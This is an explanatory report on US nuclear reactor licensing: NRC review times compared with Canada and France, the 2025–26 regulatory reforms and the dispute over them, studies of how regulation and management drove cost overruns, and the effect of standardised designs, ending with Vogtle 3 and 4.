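Nobody can yet tell whether Part 53 saves time. Kemmerer and Long Mott used a similar risk-based method, but under Part 50, so the NRC's quick approval of them was not a result of the new rules.

### Measured review times

Signal49 Research's *Time to Build* (2026) compares the time from application to decision in the United States, Canada and France. Its American data cover 55 construction permits under Part 50 and seven combined licences. The table adds the two recent permits.

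| Application filed | Approval | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–69 | Construction permit | 1.5 years on average |
| 1970–74 | Construction permit | 2.7 years on average |
| 2007–09 | Combined licence | 7.0 years on average |
| March 2024 (Kemmerer) | Construction permit | 2.0 years |
| March 2025 (Long Mott) | Construction permit | 1.6 years |

Signal49 Research gives 6.6 years for the combined licences, but the dates it lists for the seven average 7.0.

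The NRC reviewed Long Mott almost as quickly as the AEC reviewed reactors in the late 1960s. The combined licences look much slower partly because they cover operation as well as construction. They are more fairly compared with the two older approvals together, which took about eight years on average, two for the construction permit and six for the operating licence. That total overstates the wait, because companies were building their plants during much of the six years.

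The reported length of a review also depends on which steps are counted. NRC (2026) says that its staff finished their technical review of Kemmerer in less than 18 months, but that excludes the initial check for completeness and the final hearing and decision. Long Mott met its 18-month schedule by a few days, counting from when the NRC accepted the application, but it took more than 19 months from filing.

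Several changes slowed reviews after about 1970. Reactors had become much larger, so reviewers could rely less on experience with earlier plants. A new law required environmental impact statements, and in 1971 the courts ordered the AEC to comply with it fully. Another law added an antitrust review by the Justice Department. Opponents also began to contest hearings that had often gone unchallenged.

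The Atomic Energy Commission was short of reviewers. Its regulatory staff grew by about 60 per cent, from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, while Signal49 Research reports that licence applications grew by 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970. Some applications would have had to wait even without new requirements.

### Time spent by the applicant

These figures include time the regulator spent waiting for the company. Of two of the slowest construction permits from the early 1970s, one took more than six years and the other more than seven. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, the company had to move the site because the original was too close to an air force base. At Shearon Harris in North Carolina, the company made major changes to its application because of poor economic conditions.

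The NRC took about four years each to approve the combined licences for Vogtle in Georgia and Summer in South Carolina, and between 6.6 and 9.0 years to approve each of the other five. Finan attributes the slow cases largely to companies that cut their spending in response to the market. Signal49 Research adds that many developers waited to see how Vogtle and Summer turned out, and that they lacked the federal loan guarantees that helped Vogtle. Only Vogtle's reactors have been completed.

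Finan's explanation is more persuasive because it comes from an organisation that wants the NRC to move faster and so has little reason to excuse its delays. The explanation suggests that a motivated applicant could have got a combined licence in about four years, though even Vogtle's review ran longer than planned, mainly because the NRC was still reviewing the plant's reactor design. None of these figures separates the months the NRC spent working from those it spent waiting for an answer, so its exact share of the time is unknown.

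The length of a review also leaves out the time before a company applies. TerraPower introduced its reactor design in August 2020 and applied for the Kemmerer permit in March 2024, so it spent about three and a half years on the project before the two-year review began, consulting the NRC for some of that time. The NRC issued the permit five months ahead of its first schedule, but TerraPower now expects to finish the plant in 2030, three years later than the Department of Energy originally wanted.

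Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision on the Long Mott plant in 2027, and full-scale construction would need a further decision after that, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. A review that took a few months longer might therefore not have delayed the plant's opening.

### Canada and France

Signal49 Research puts the total licensing time for a new large plant at about eight years in the United States, 7.7 in Canada and four in France. The Canadian figure is made up of three years for an impact assessment and site licence, 2.7 for a construction licence and two for an operating licence.

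These totals are not very comparable. The American total is an average from applications filed between 1965 and 1983. The Canadian one is an official expectation, and no nuclear project has yet completed Canada's current impact assessment process. The French one combines a historical average of three years for construction approval with a one-year standard for operating approval, which can stretch to two. Recent construction approvals have taken more similar amounts of time. Canada took 2.5 years to approve a small reactor at Darlington in Ontario, and the United States took two years to approve Kemmerer.

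France seems to have licensed reactors faster than the United States. It approved construction of the Flamanville 3 reactor in less than a year, in 2006 and 2007. One state-owned utility ordered long runs of similar reactors from one main manufacturer, so officials rarely had to review an unfamiliar design. But the French government also grants construction approvals itself, and it gave the public little part in licensing until the mid-2000s. Another country could copy the standard designs without limiting public participation, although it might not save as much time.

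### The speed-up of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which, among other things, required the NRC to develop a quicker way to license reactors on former industrial sites. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The order also directed the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards, to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power, and to reduce the advisory committee to the minimum the law allows.

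According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the NRC was supposed to propose revised rules within nine months and finish them within 18, which meant by February and November 2026. It did not propose its 553-page rewrite of the main reactor rules until July. Its chairman then expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

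The order is only one reason reviews have become faster. Finan says it drove the cut in Kemmerer's schedule, but the original 27-month plan was already shorter than recent reviews, and the commissioners had shortened mandatory hearings a year before the order. TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* also credits the company's complete application and quick answers.

AI may also have helped. An NRC official said in June 2026 that AI tools were shortening reviews, and *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) puts the saving at months. The tools' effect is hard to separate from that of parallel reviews without a comparison of similar applications reviewed with and without them.

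Two rules from late 2026 may save more time. The first is the October rule on reusing test data from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The Heritage Foundation and several reactor companies supported the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized it, and some commenters worried that secrecy around military data would weaken civilian oversight. In response, the NRC added language confirming that safety standards stay the same.

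The second rule lets contested hearings start soon after a board admits a contention, instead of after the staff finish their technical review. The NRC expects most hearings to take 11 to 13.5 months. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), the agency's general counsel said that hearings will never be the step that holds up a licensing decision.

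Challengers keep the same basic right to a hearing, but using it may get harder. They will have to argue while the staff's conclusions are still changing, and new issues raised after the standard completion date must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. That test could apply even to a serious flaw found in the final safety evaluation.

### The dispute over independence and safety

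Supporters of the reforms argue that the NRC can work faster without lowering its standards. Their best example is parallel review, in which the same people read the same documents without waiting for one another. The safety review for Kemmerer also finished 11 per cent under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*.

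The most detailed criticism comes from Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pressuring regulators to accept more risk and that the 2025 order makes the NRC less independent. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the reactor companies that will power their data centres. Khlaaf is the engineer who proposed in 2023 that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety before they operate, as nuclear companies do.

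Guerra and Khlaaf's strongest objection concerns radiation. American rules use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. They also require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. Guerra and Khlaaf say that nobody has a well-tested replacement for either the model or this requirement. The NRC rejected petitions to depart from the linear model in 2021, four years before the order required it to reconsider the model.

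Part 53 drops the requirement to keep public radiation doses from a plant's discharges as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC says its general radiation rules are enough. The change may matter little if those rules stay as they are, but the order also told the NRC to reconsider them. Looser dose rules would reduce the protection a licence requires, unlike running reviews in parallel.

Guerra and Khlaaf also object to companies using language models to write their licence applications. Engineers are supposed to learn why a plant is safe, and where it might not be, by working through the argument themselves. A fluent application could hide that nobody had done this. The objection is weaker for a tool that helps NRC staff find a missing document, but serious if reviewers start to rely on software for their safety judgments.

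Deadlines can put pressure on a review even when the written standards stay the same. The NRC lost about 500 employees between January 2025 and April 2026 and hired only 65. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024) identified the safety evaluation, the environmental statement and the mandatory hearing as the main limits on how many applications the NRC could handle. If many more companies apply, the remaining staff will have to miss deadlines, ask fewer questions or make reviews more efficient.

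The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will do less to catch the staff's mistakes. A rule published on 17 November 2026 would focus the committee on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and end its routine review of licence renewals, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). This seems sensible for a tenth copy of a familiar reactor, but it is riskier if the staff fail to notice that something about that copy is new.

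The reforms could even slow some projects. Signal49 Research warns that if the public stops seeing the NRC as independent, opponents may bring more lawsuits, which would offset some of the time saved.

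## Safety requirements that change while a plant is being built

Building an American reactor has usually taken much longer than getting permission to build it. Reactors begun in 1974 and 1975 took eleven years on average, though their owners had planned on less than six, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986). Many people blame these delays and the cost of reactors on regulatory ratcheting, because the AEC and then the NRC often applied new requirements to partly built plants. They are partly right, but bad management can cause much the same delays and overspending, and the main studies don't reliably separate the two causes.

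### How one new rule holds up a building site

If the NRC requires an extra cooling pipe before the beam in its path has been installed, an engineer can redraw the beam. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut a hole in it and reinforce what is left. If the beam cannot take a hole, engineers have to reroute the pipes, which may get in the way of something else. The think tank Institute for Progress gives a similar example in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) and adds that everyone else might have to stop work in the meantime.

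The altered work also needs new paperwork and another inspection. At Diablo Canyon in California, a crew that found two components in each other's way could not just move one, as it would have at an ordinary power station. Someone had to tag and record the conflict, and an engineer had to evaluate it and approve a new drawing. This took days or weeks and happened thousands of times. Meanwhile, the crew moved to another job, set up again, and later moved back.

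United Engineers and Constructors, which worked on several reactors, described a "triple penalty" for failed inspections and design changes (Benson, 2022, *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*). The builder pays to do the work, remove it and do it again.

Idle time can waste as many hours as rework. IFP cites a 1980 study of craft workers at nuclear sites, who lost 11 hours a week to shortages of materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours, less than a quarter of the total, to redoing work. Design changes probably caused some of the shortages and crowding too, but a badly run site would have had these problems anyway.

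A delay also gives the regulator more time to add rules. Consider a reactor that would take six years to build under fixed rules, and a regulator that issues four new requirements a year, each of which adds a month. The first six years bring 24 requirements and two years of delay. Those two years bring eight more requirements, which add another eight months, and so on, until the plant opens after nine years. If a plant should take *T* years and each year's new rules add a fraction *f* of a year, it takes *T* ÷ (1 − *f*) years. With six requirements a year instead of four, *f* rises from a third to a half and the same plant takes twelve years, so a 50% increase in new requirements doubles the delay from three years to six.

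The Energy Information Administration listed this feedback as one possible reason why plants that took longer to build also used more labour and materials. Others were the cost of laying off and rehiring workers, wages paid to idle workers, and low morale on projects that seemed endless. The agency could not tell from its data which mattered most.

### Why two licences left builders exposed

Under the older two-step procedure, a plant could get its operating licence only if it met all the requirements then in force, including any the NRC had added since construction began. A company that had nearly finished its plant could not realistically refuse a change. *The impact of regulatory licensing processes on U.S. civilian nuclear power plant* (Taylor, Ford and Reinschmidt, 2010) identifies this licensing condition as part of what made ratcheting possible.

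Changing safety requirements during construction also weakened builders' incentive to save money. Nobody could fix a price for work whose scope kept changing, so utilities signed cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the builder's expenses and pay a fee on top.

The combined licence was supposed to solve this by settling the design before construction. Taylor and colleagues tested that idea in a computer simulation that links the technical work on a plant to the public's perception of its risks. They found that pressure for new rules can still cause serious delays and overspending under a combined licence if society exaggerates those risks. The simulation cannot show how often this will happen, because its results depend on an assumption about how strongly public alarm affects regulators.

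At least one safety requirement has changed while plants were being built. In 2009 the NRC required new reactor designs to withstand the impact of a large airliner. Westinghouse had applied for approval of its AP1000 design seven years earlier and had to change the building around the reactor. IFP reports that some people blame the change for delays at Vogtle and Summer, the two plants that were to use the design.

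Fixing a design before construction can also cause problems. The AP1000's equipment was packed so tightly that builders could not install some of it as drawn, and under the combined licence they needed extra approvals to depart from the drawings. The new procedure therefore made it harder for builders to correct their own mistakes, although the older one had made it too easy for regulators to change a plant during construction.

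### What the American studies measured

The Energy Information Administration's data cover 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The table gives overnight costs, which exclude interest, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. Eight of the reactors in the last two rows were about 90 per cent complete, so their final figures are partly estimates.

| Construction began | Cost expected at the start | Cost expected halfway | Final cost | Months expected at the start | Months taken |
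|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $414 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $552 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $683 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $824 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $1,132 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $1,065 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

The final cost nearly quadrupled in eight years. Interest and rising prices added to this, but additional labour, materials, equipment and land accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in total cost. Utilities also kept raising their estimates during construction. A steady flow of new rules would produce this pattern, but so would poor estimating.

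Estimating how much of the increase was due to regulation requires a way to measure regulation. In *Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Mooz (1978) used the date of the construction permit. He compared 39 reactors and found that cost rose by about $140 per kilowatt with each later permit year, after allowing for size, location, cooling towers and the experience of the engineering firm. But safety rules are only one of many things that change from year to year, and Mooz said that he had not identified the reasons for the trend.

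Mooz also found that the wait for a construction permit had no significant effect of its own on cost, even though the wait grew by about five months a year for applications made between 1966 and 1971. This fits the chemical plant example, where a year's delay at the drawing stage cost little. But he could test only the part of the wait that the date and his other variables did not explain, so the $140 may include some of the wait's effect.

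In his 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff used the size of the nuclear industry as a proxy for regulation. He reasoned that a larger industry draws more attention to its hazards, which leads to more rules. His sample was 46 reactors completed between 1972 and 1978, nearly all with permits from 1967 to early 1971. The Energy Information Administration reproduces his equation, in which a reactor's cost varies with total nuclear capacity raised to the power 0.577. Each doubling of capacity therefore made a reactor about 49 per cent more expensive, while doubling the number of reactors an engineering firm had designed reduced the cost by only 7 per cent.

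Komanoff's equation accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in his data (an R-squared of 0.92). That does not prove he was right about regulation, because a fast-growing industry may also run short of good welders and managers, which would raise costs in the same way. Phung complained in *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs* that critics like Komanoff ignored rising costs throughout the economy. This objection is weaker because Komanoff had already adjusted for inflation in construction.

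James Hewlett, Robin Cantor and Colleen Rizy did the Energy Information Administration's own analysis. They tried a weighted count of regulations and then Komanoff's measure, but neither predicted costs better than the passage of time did, since the number of rules rose almost every year. They settled on two variables.

- The date construction began stands for the rules in force at the start, combined with whatever the industry had learned by then. Cost rose by about 9 per cent with each later year.
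- The length of construction stands for rules that changed along the way, combined with poor management. A build that took 1 per cent longer cost about 1.2 per cent more.

Each of the two variables that Hewlett, Cantor and Rizy used combines the effect of regulation with something else, and they could not separate the two. The first also reflects experience, so if experience was lowering costs, the 9 per cent understates the effect of the rules. Canterbery, in *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*, warns that the second could overstate it. When a company tears out its own bad work and rebuilds it, the plant takes longer and costs more, and the NRC may have had little to do with it.

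Utilities were ordering larger reactors at the same time as regulators were adding rules, so some of the delay that people blame on the rules came from the utilities' choice of a bigger plant. A reactor 25 per cent larger typically took 18 per cent longer to build. It would have cost 12 per cent less per kilowatt if it had taken no longer, but the longer build was associated with a 22 per cent increase in cost, which more than cancelled the saving.

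The largest estimate of regulation's effect comes from a 1980 study, apparently by Paik and Schriver. IFP reports that the study found that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent and the labour it needed by 137 per cent. Any such estimate needs a measure of regulation that does not simply rise with time, and Hewlett, Cantor and Rizy looked for one without success.

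### Where the extra money went

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses a government cost model to divide the cost of one standard type of plant, with a Westinghouse reactor, into 61 accounts. Indirect costs caused 72 per cent of the increase in cost between 1976 and 1987. These costs support construction and include engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Direct costs cover the labour, materials and equipment that go into the physical plant.

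Some of that engineering and supervision dealt with new rules, but some would have been necessary at any badly planned site. The government's 1988 notes on the cost model list growing regulation as a cause, along with constant redesign, too little time between engineering and construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. The notes do not give a cost for each.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then made a narrower estimate for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase in its direct cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on the site. IFP cites this result as showing that regulation caused at least 30 per cent of the increase for whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The estimate does not support that claim because it covers a different period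 and a part of the plant that made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the total cost in 1976 and 1987.

The 30 per cent also depends on how the researchers classified the causes. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed slower installation of steel and concrete to on-site safety interference, research and development, and a category they call "worsening despite doing", which includes falling morale and late deliveries. They counted the quality-assurance programmes that companies developed to satisfy the NRC as research and development. They also put the AP1000's thicker walls in that category, because they trace them mainly to its new cooling system. A broader definition of regulation would include the quality-assurance work, and at least part of the extra wall thickness if the airliner rule contributed to it. On the other hand, the researchers assigned these causes by judgement, drawing on patents and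 journal papers, and did not measure how many hours inspectors held up the work.

### Plants caught by Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the NRC stopped issuing licences for a time and wrote hundreds of new requirements. Ted Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, cites research he did with Jessica Lovering and Arthur Yip. They found that reactors that were under construction then and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

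This comparison exaggerates the accident's effect. Suppose two utilities began similar reactors in 1970, and one finished in eight years while the other took eleven because of poor planning. The comparison counts the first as a pre-accident plant and the second as a post-accident plant, although the second was already in trouble before 1979. Sorting reactors by completion date puts the slow ones in the later group. That group also contains more reactors begun in the mid-1970s, when costs were already much higher.

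Costs were already rising steeply before the accident. A 2022 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that they rose by 190 per cent among the 48 reactors started in 1967 or later and finished before the accident.

Even so, the accident made a difference. The rate at which workers installed steel and concrete at nuclear sites dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. From 1976 to 1987 it fell by about 40 per cent for steel and 50 per cent for concrete, while the equivalent rate for American construction in general fell much less. Workers at so many sites would probably not have slowed down in the same year unless something had changed for all of them.

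The equipment that the new rules required seems to have been a small part of the cost. IFP puts the added cost of the safety changes at 10 per cent for labour and 15 per cent for materials in a new plant. The changes would have cost more at a half-built plant, because builders had to undo finished work, but it would take a great deal of rework and delay to turn increases of 10 or 15 per cent into the near-tripling that Nordhaus cites.

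Researchers disagree about whether the accident lengthened construction. Benson and an earlier study both found a statistically significant effect, but Benson notes that Csereklyei and colleagues found none in a worldwide sample. Utilities still finished many of the plants they had begun before the accident. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that American nuclear generation more than doubled by 1990 as those plants opened.

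### Regulators or managers

Nordhaus argues that reactor costs jumped twice, each time just after regulators rewrote the rules. The first jump followed the 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews in a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and the second followed the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors completed under the rules revised after the ruling took more than two years longer than earlier ones and cost about 25 per cent more. The timing supports Nordhaus's argument, but the size of the first jump gives it little support, because a 25 per cent rise cannot account for all of the 190 per cent increase before the accident.

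The jumps also depend on grouping reactors by when they were finished. When reactors are grouped by when construction began, as in the table above, the cost rises with every group until the last. That looks more like the gradual ratcheting that Nordhaus rejects, though regulators would be responsible for gradual ratcheting too.

IFP has better evidence of how rules could have raised costs. The number of regulatory guides, in which the AEC and NRC described acceptable ways to design and build a plant, grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, estimated that new requirements over the 1970s roughly doubled the labour, materials and equipment needed for each unit of capacity, and tripled the engineering. The group had a reason to blame the industry's regulator, but Komanoff, who was then campaigning against nuclear power, quoted the same estimate. It also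 fits the growth in engineering and supervision that Eash-Gates and colleagues found later.

Quality control accounts for 23 per cent of the cost of concrete at a nuclear plant and 41 per cent of the cost of structural steel, according to a 2017 estimate cited by IFP. The reinforcing steel is often the same as in any other building, and the extra money pays for testing it and recording where it went. These requirements also discourage manufacturers from competing for the work, which raises prices further.

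The main evidence against blaming regulators is that some companies built reactors for much less than others under the same federal rules. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed construction themselves built reactors for about 35 per cent less than those that hired an outside manager. As they gained experience, their costs also fell relative to those of the other utilities.

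Better management may not explain all of the 35 per cent. Utilities that managed their own projects may have been the most capable to begin with. In 1981 Komanoff found the opposite result. The six reactors in his sample that utilities had designed and built themselves cost more than the other 40. Six reactors is a small sample, but the conflicting results make it risky to treat self-management as a reliable way to save money.

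Komanoff has since come to support nuclear power. In *Nuclear Power*, Komanoff (2026) describes a new paper written with James Boucher, in which they blame Georgia Power for mismanaging two projects at the same site, Vogtle 1 and 2 in the 1980s and Vogtle 3 and 4 more recently. The second project had a combined licence, so the old two-step procedure cannot explain why it went wrong. Komanoff and Boucher predict that new reactors will cost an average of $8,200 per kilowatt or less, about half what Georgia Power spent on Vogtle 3 and 4. If those reactors are built, their cost will be a good test of whether management was to blame.

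Some of the early cost increases had little to do with safety rules. Costs rose by 15 to 20 per cent between March 1967 and March 1968, according to an AEC report described in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*. Part of that rise came from higher prices for labour and materials, which also affected coal and oil plants. The studies above adjust for such price increases, so higher prices explain utilities' complaints about their bills in 1968 better than they explain the increases in the table.

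Defenders of the NRC also point out that many rules answered real faults. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned a room that held the cables for several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, and the NRC responded with new fire standards. Regulators had not considered earthquakes in the design of nuclear plants until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. They also found that tornadoes threatened far more sites than they had assumed. These cases are good reasons for the rules, but they do not reduce regulation's share of the cost, because a justified rule can be as expensive as a pointless one. The Cato Institute article concludes that nobody knows whether the added safety was worth the money.

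### Regulation's share of the increase

In the Energy Information Administration's results, the overnight cost rose from $623 per kilowatt for reactors begun in 1966–67 to $2,346 for those begun in 1974–75, an increase of $1,723. An increase of 9 per cent a year for eight years would have doubled the cost, adding about $620. Construction also took 45 per cent longer, which by the 1.2-to-1 relationship is associated with a further 56 per cent increase in cost. By this rough calculation, the two effects together would have added about $1,320.

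Regulation accounted for about 36 per cent of the rise if it caused all of the yearly trend and none of the extra construction time, and about 76 per cent if it caused all of both. The 1980 study's estimate of a 176 per cent increase, applied to the $623 reactors, would account for about 64 per cent of the rise. That is between the two figures, although the 1980 study used different data.

A third to three-quarters is a reasonable range for reactors begun in those years. The true share could be below that range if the yearly trend includes much besides regulation, or above it if experience was lowering costs and offsetting part of what the rules added.

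Rules that changed during construction probably account for less of the cost increase than regulation as a whole. This calculation counts their effect as part of the extra construction time, which alone would have raised the cost of a 1966–67 reactor by about $350, or a fifth of the actual increase. That fifth also includes the effect of poor management. The share grows when the same percentage is applied to a reactor that stricter rules have already made more expensive, so a late requirement adds more to the cost of a project that has many other requirements to meet.

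To separate the effects of late rules from those of poor management, Hewlett, Cantor and Rizy recommended reviewing each plant's construction history to find out who or what caused each design change and piece of rework.

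## Approving one design for many plants

A regulator can review a reactor design once and let every later plant rely on the result. The NRC calls this design certification. When a plant uses a certified design, the NRC mainly reviews the site, the owner and anything that differs from the standard. This should shorten reviews, let crews repeat work they already know, and spare builders some of the late changes that hurt older plants. Studies of past reactors suggest that repetition helps. But the first American project to complete the whole procedure, Vogtle 3 and 4, opened seven years late.

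### What a frozen design saves and costs

Suppose a design takes 40 years of reviewers' time to check and a site takes 10. Reviewing ten plants would take 500 years of that time if each had its own design, but 140 if they all shared one. The first applicant gains little, because reviewers still have to check the whole design.

The plants also have to be alike. General Electric offered its BWR-6 reactor in three vessel sizes, and each needed its own safety analysis, according to *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. American utilities seldom built the same plant twice. Four main suppliers designed the reactors, and about 20 engineering firms adapted them for each utility.

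Freezing a design makes it harder to improve. General Electric's third series of boiling-water reactors had two external cooling loops instead of five, and a rule that tied utilities to the second series would have delayed this simpler reactor. A fault in a shared design also affects every plant that uses it. If the fault is discovered after the eighth plant opens, the owners have to repair all eight, although they can share the solution.

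The NRC's certification of Vogtle's AP1000 design restricts changes to some parts of the design more than others. An owner needs an exemption to depart from the top-level description and a licence amendment to change some of the more detailed material, but can change much of the rest without asking the NRC. An owner can therefore correct a mistake, but each exemption makes the plant a little less standard.

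### Evidence from past reactors

*The effect of economic growth, oil prices* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) covers 709 reactors begun around the world between 1951 and 2013. Its statistical model estimates how likely a reactor still under construction is to be connected to the grid at any given time. The model accounts for factors including the reactor's size, the year, the region, national income, economic growth and oil prices.

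A statistical comparison measured groups of similar reactors against General Electric's early boiling-water reactors. Reactors in France's CP series, which has 36 nearly identical units, were almost twice as likely as the General Electric reactors to reach the grid at any given time. A Chinese series derived from the CP design also appeared faster, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. South Korea's standard reactors showed no speed advantage over the General Electric group. However, the analysis already makes a large adjustment for how quickly Asian countries build, so the Korean estimate includes only any advantage beyond that.

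Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, studied costs as well as construction times in France and the United States, using 128 observations that counted each pair of French reactors as one. Standardisation did not stop French overnight costs from more than doubling between 1980 and 2000, but American costs rose about fourteenfold between 1972 and 1989.

They found that repetition lowers cost only when the same engineering firm builds the same model again. They put the saving on the second unit at 12.4 per cent, but their equation implies about 8 per cent for each doubling of experience, and Benson converts their results to 10 per cent. Experience with other models did not lower costs and was associated with longer construction.

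A country can also save time by building fewer reactor models at once, which simplifies work for suppliers and safety reviewers. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measure this with an index that sums the squares of each model's share of the reactors under construction. The index is 1 if all the reactors are the same model and 0.5 if two models each make up half. They estimate that moving from the average American level to the French one would shorten construction by about 17 per cent. The published version, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), reports the same pattern.

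The effect on cost is less certain. In their main model, construction that takes 1 per cent longer costs 1.9 per cent more, but this falls to 1.1 per cent when they also account for the number of nuclear patents. More patents came with higher costs, and they attribute this to innovations that made reactors safer but more expensive. A frozen design may therefore save money partly by leaving out safety improvements.

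They also compared construction times in six countries.

| Country | Reactors | Average years to build | Index of standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50 | 4.1 | 0.34 |
| South Korea | 23 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| France | 58 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 22 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| United States | 98 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

The averages alone are weak evidence for standardising. Japan built fastest with a fairly mixed fleet, while the United Kingdom had the highest index and was almost as slow as the United States. The index can also be high just because a country is building only one reactor. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel provide better evidence. They found that construction was faster when the index was higher, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries.

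People who think reactors can get cheaper often cite South Korea. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors and found that South Korea's had fallen over time. According to the Breakthrough Institute, they wanted to test the claim that rising costs are intrinsic to nuclear power because earlier studies had covered mainly France and the United States.

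Critics dispute both the data and the interpretation. Reported overnight costs depend on how each utility keeps its accounts, on corrections for inflation and exchange rates, and on whether the utility is honest. Benson studied construction time instead, partly for this reason. South Korea's short construction times are easier to verify, but plants can be quick to build without getting cheaper.

Benson's study uses detailed design data, such as coolant temperature and the number of cooling loops, for reactors worldwide. Standardised designs took about 10 per cent less time to build than custom ones. Yet in the average country, building more reactors of the same family did not speed up construction. This is consistent with Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who found that repeating a model saved money but not time. Benson's families also include designs that changed from one plant to the next,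 so the result does not isolate the effect of repeating an identical design.

Benson was mainly interested in whether politics affected construction times. Reactors took about 9.5 per cent longer to build for each additional standard deviation of power that a country gave to regional and local governments, or about eight months longer for a typical large reactor. The link disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Either unmeasured differences in design explain the link, or too few models have been built in politically different countries to tell.

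### What country comparisons can separate

All these studies have trouble isolating the effect of standard designs. France had both standard designs and a single state-owned utility that did its own engineering, so a comparison with the United States cannot easily show which of these made construction faster. Benson controls for national income and for whether private investors owned the utility, but neither captures everything a single national buyer can do.

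Korean wages were rising, so low wages could not have made later Korean reactors cheaper than earlier ones, although they could have made a Korean reactor cheaper than an American one without any learning.

Cheap state loans may help a project keep going when private lenders would pull back, though they do not directly lower overnight cost. Csereklyei and colleagues found no significant delays at Chinese-built plants after the 2008 financial crisis, while every reactor then under construction in the United States and the European Union was late. In China, government bodies and state utilities could supply much of the money.

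The most convincing comparison is between successive copies of a reactor design built by the same firm in the same country. India's own heavy-water reactors took less and less time to build, even though India is a federal country with strong regional governments. A country probably does not need French-style centralisation to benefit from repetition, but it must build the same design more than once or twice.

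### Vogtle 3 and 4

Vogtle's owners applied for a combined licence in 2008, and the NRC issued it on 10 February 2012. While they waited, they signed a contract with Westinghouse and its partners that put most of the risk of overruns on the builders. When Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, Southern Nuclear, a sister company of the lead owner Georgia Power, took over the project.

The planned dates and most of the costs below come from the Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), written by engineers working for the staff of Georgia's utility regulator.

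| | Unit 3 opens | Unit 4 opens | Cost without financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | April 2016 | April 2017 | About $10 billion |
| Approved by the state in January 2018 | November 2021 | November 2022 | $17.1 billion |
| Outcome | July 2023 | April 2024 | About $21 billion |

The total came to more than $35 billion, over twice Georgia Power's first forecast, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

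The combined licence did keep Vogtle's finished reactors from sitting idle while waiting for permission to run. According to the NRC's review of its own performance, *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), the agency authorised operation about a week after the company reported that a unit had passed all its required checks. Unit 3 then took another year to enter service because of problems during testing.

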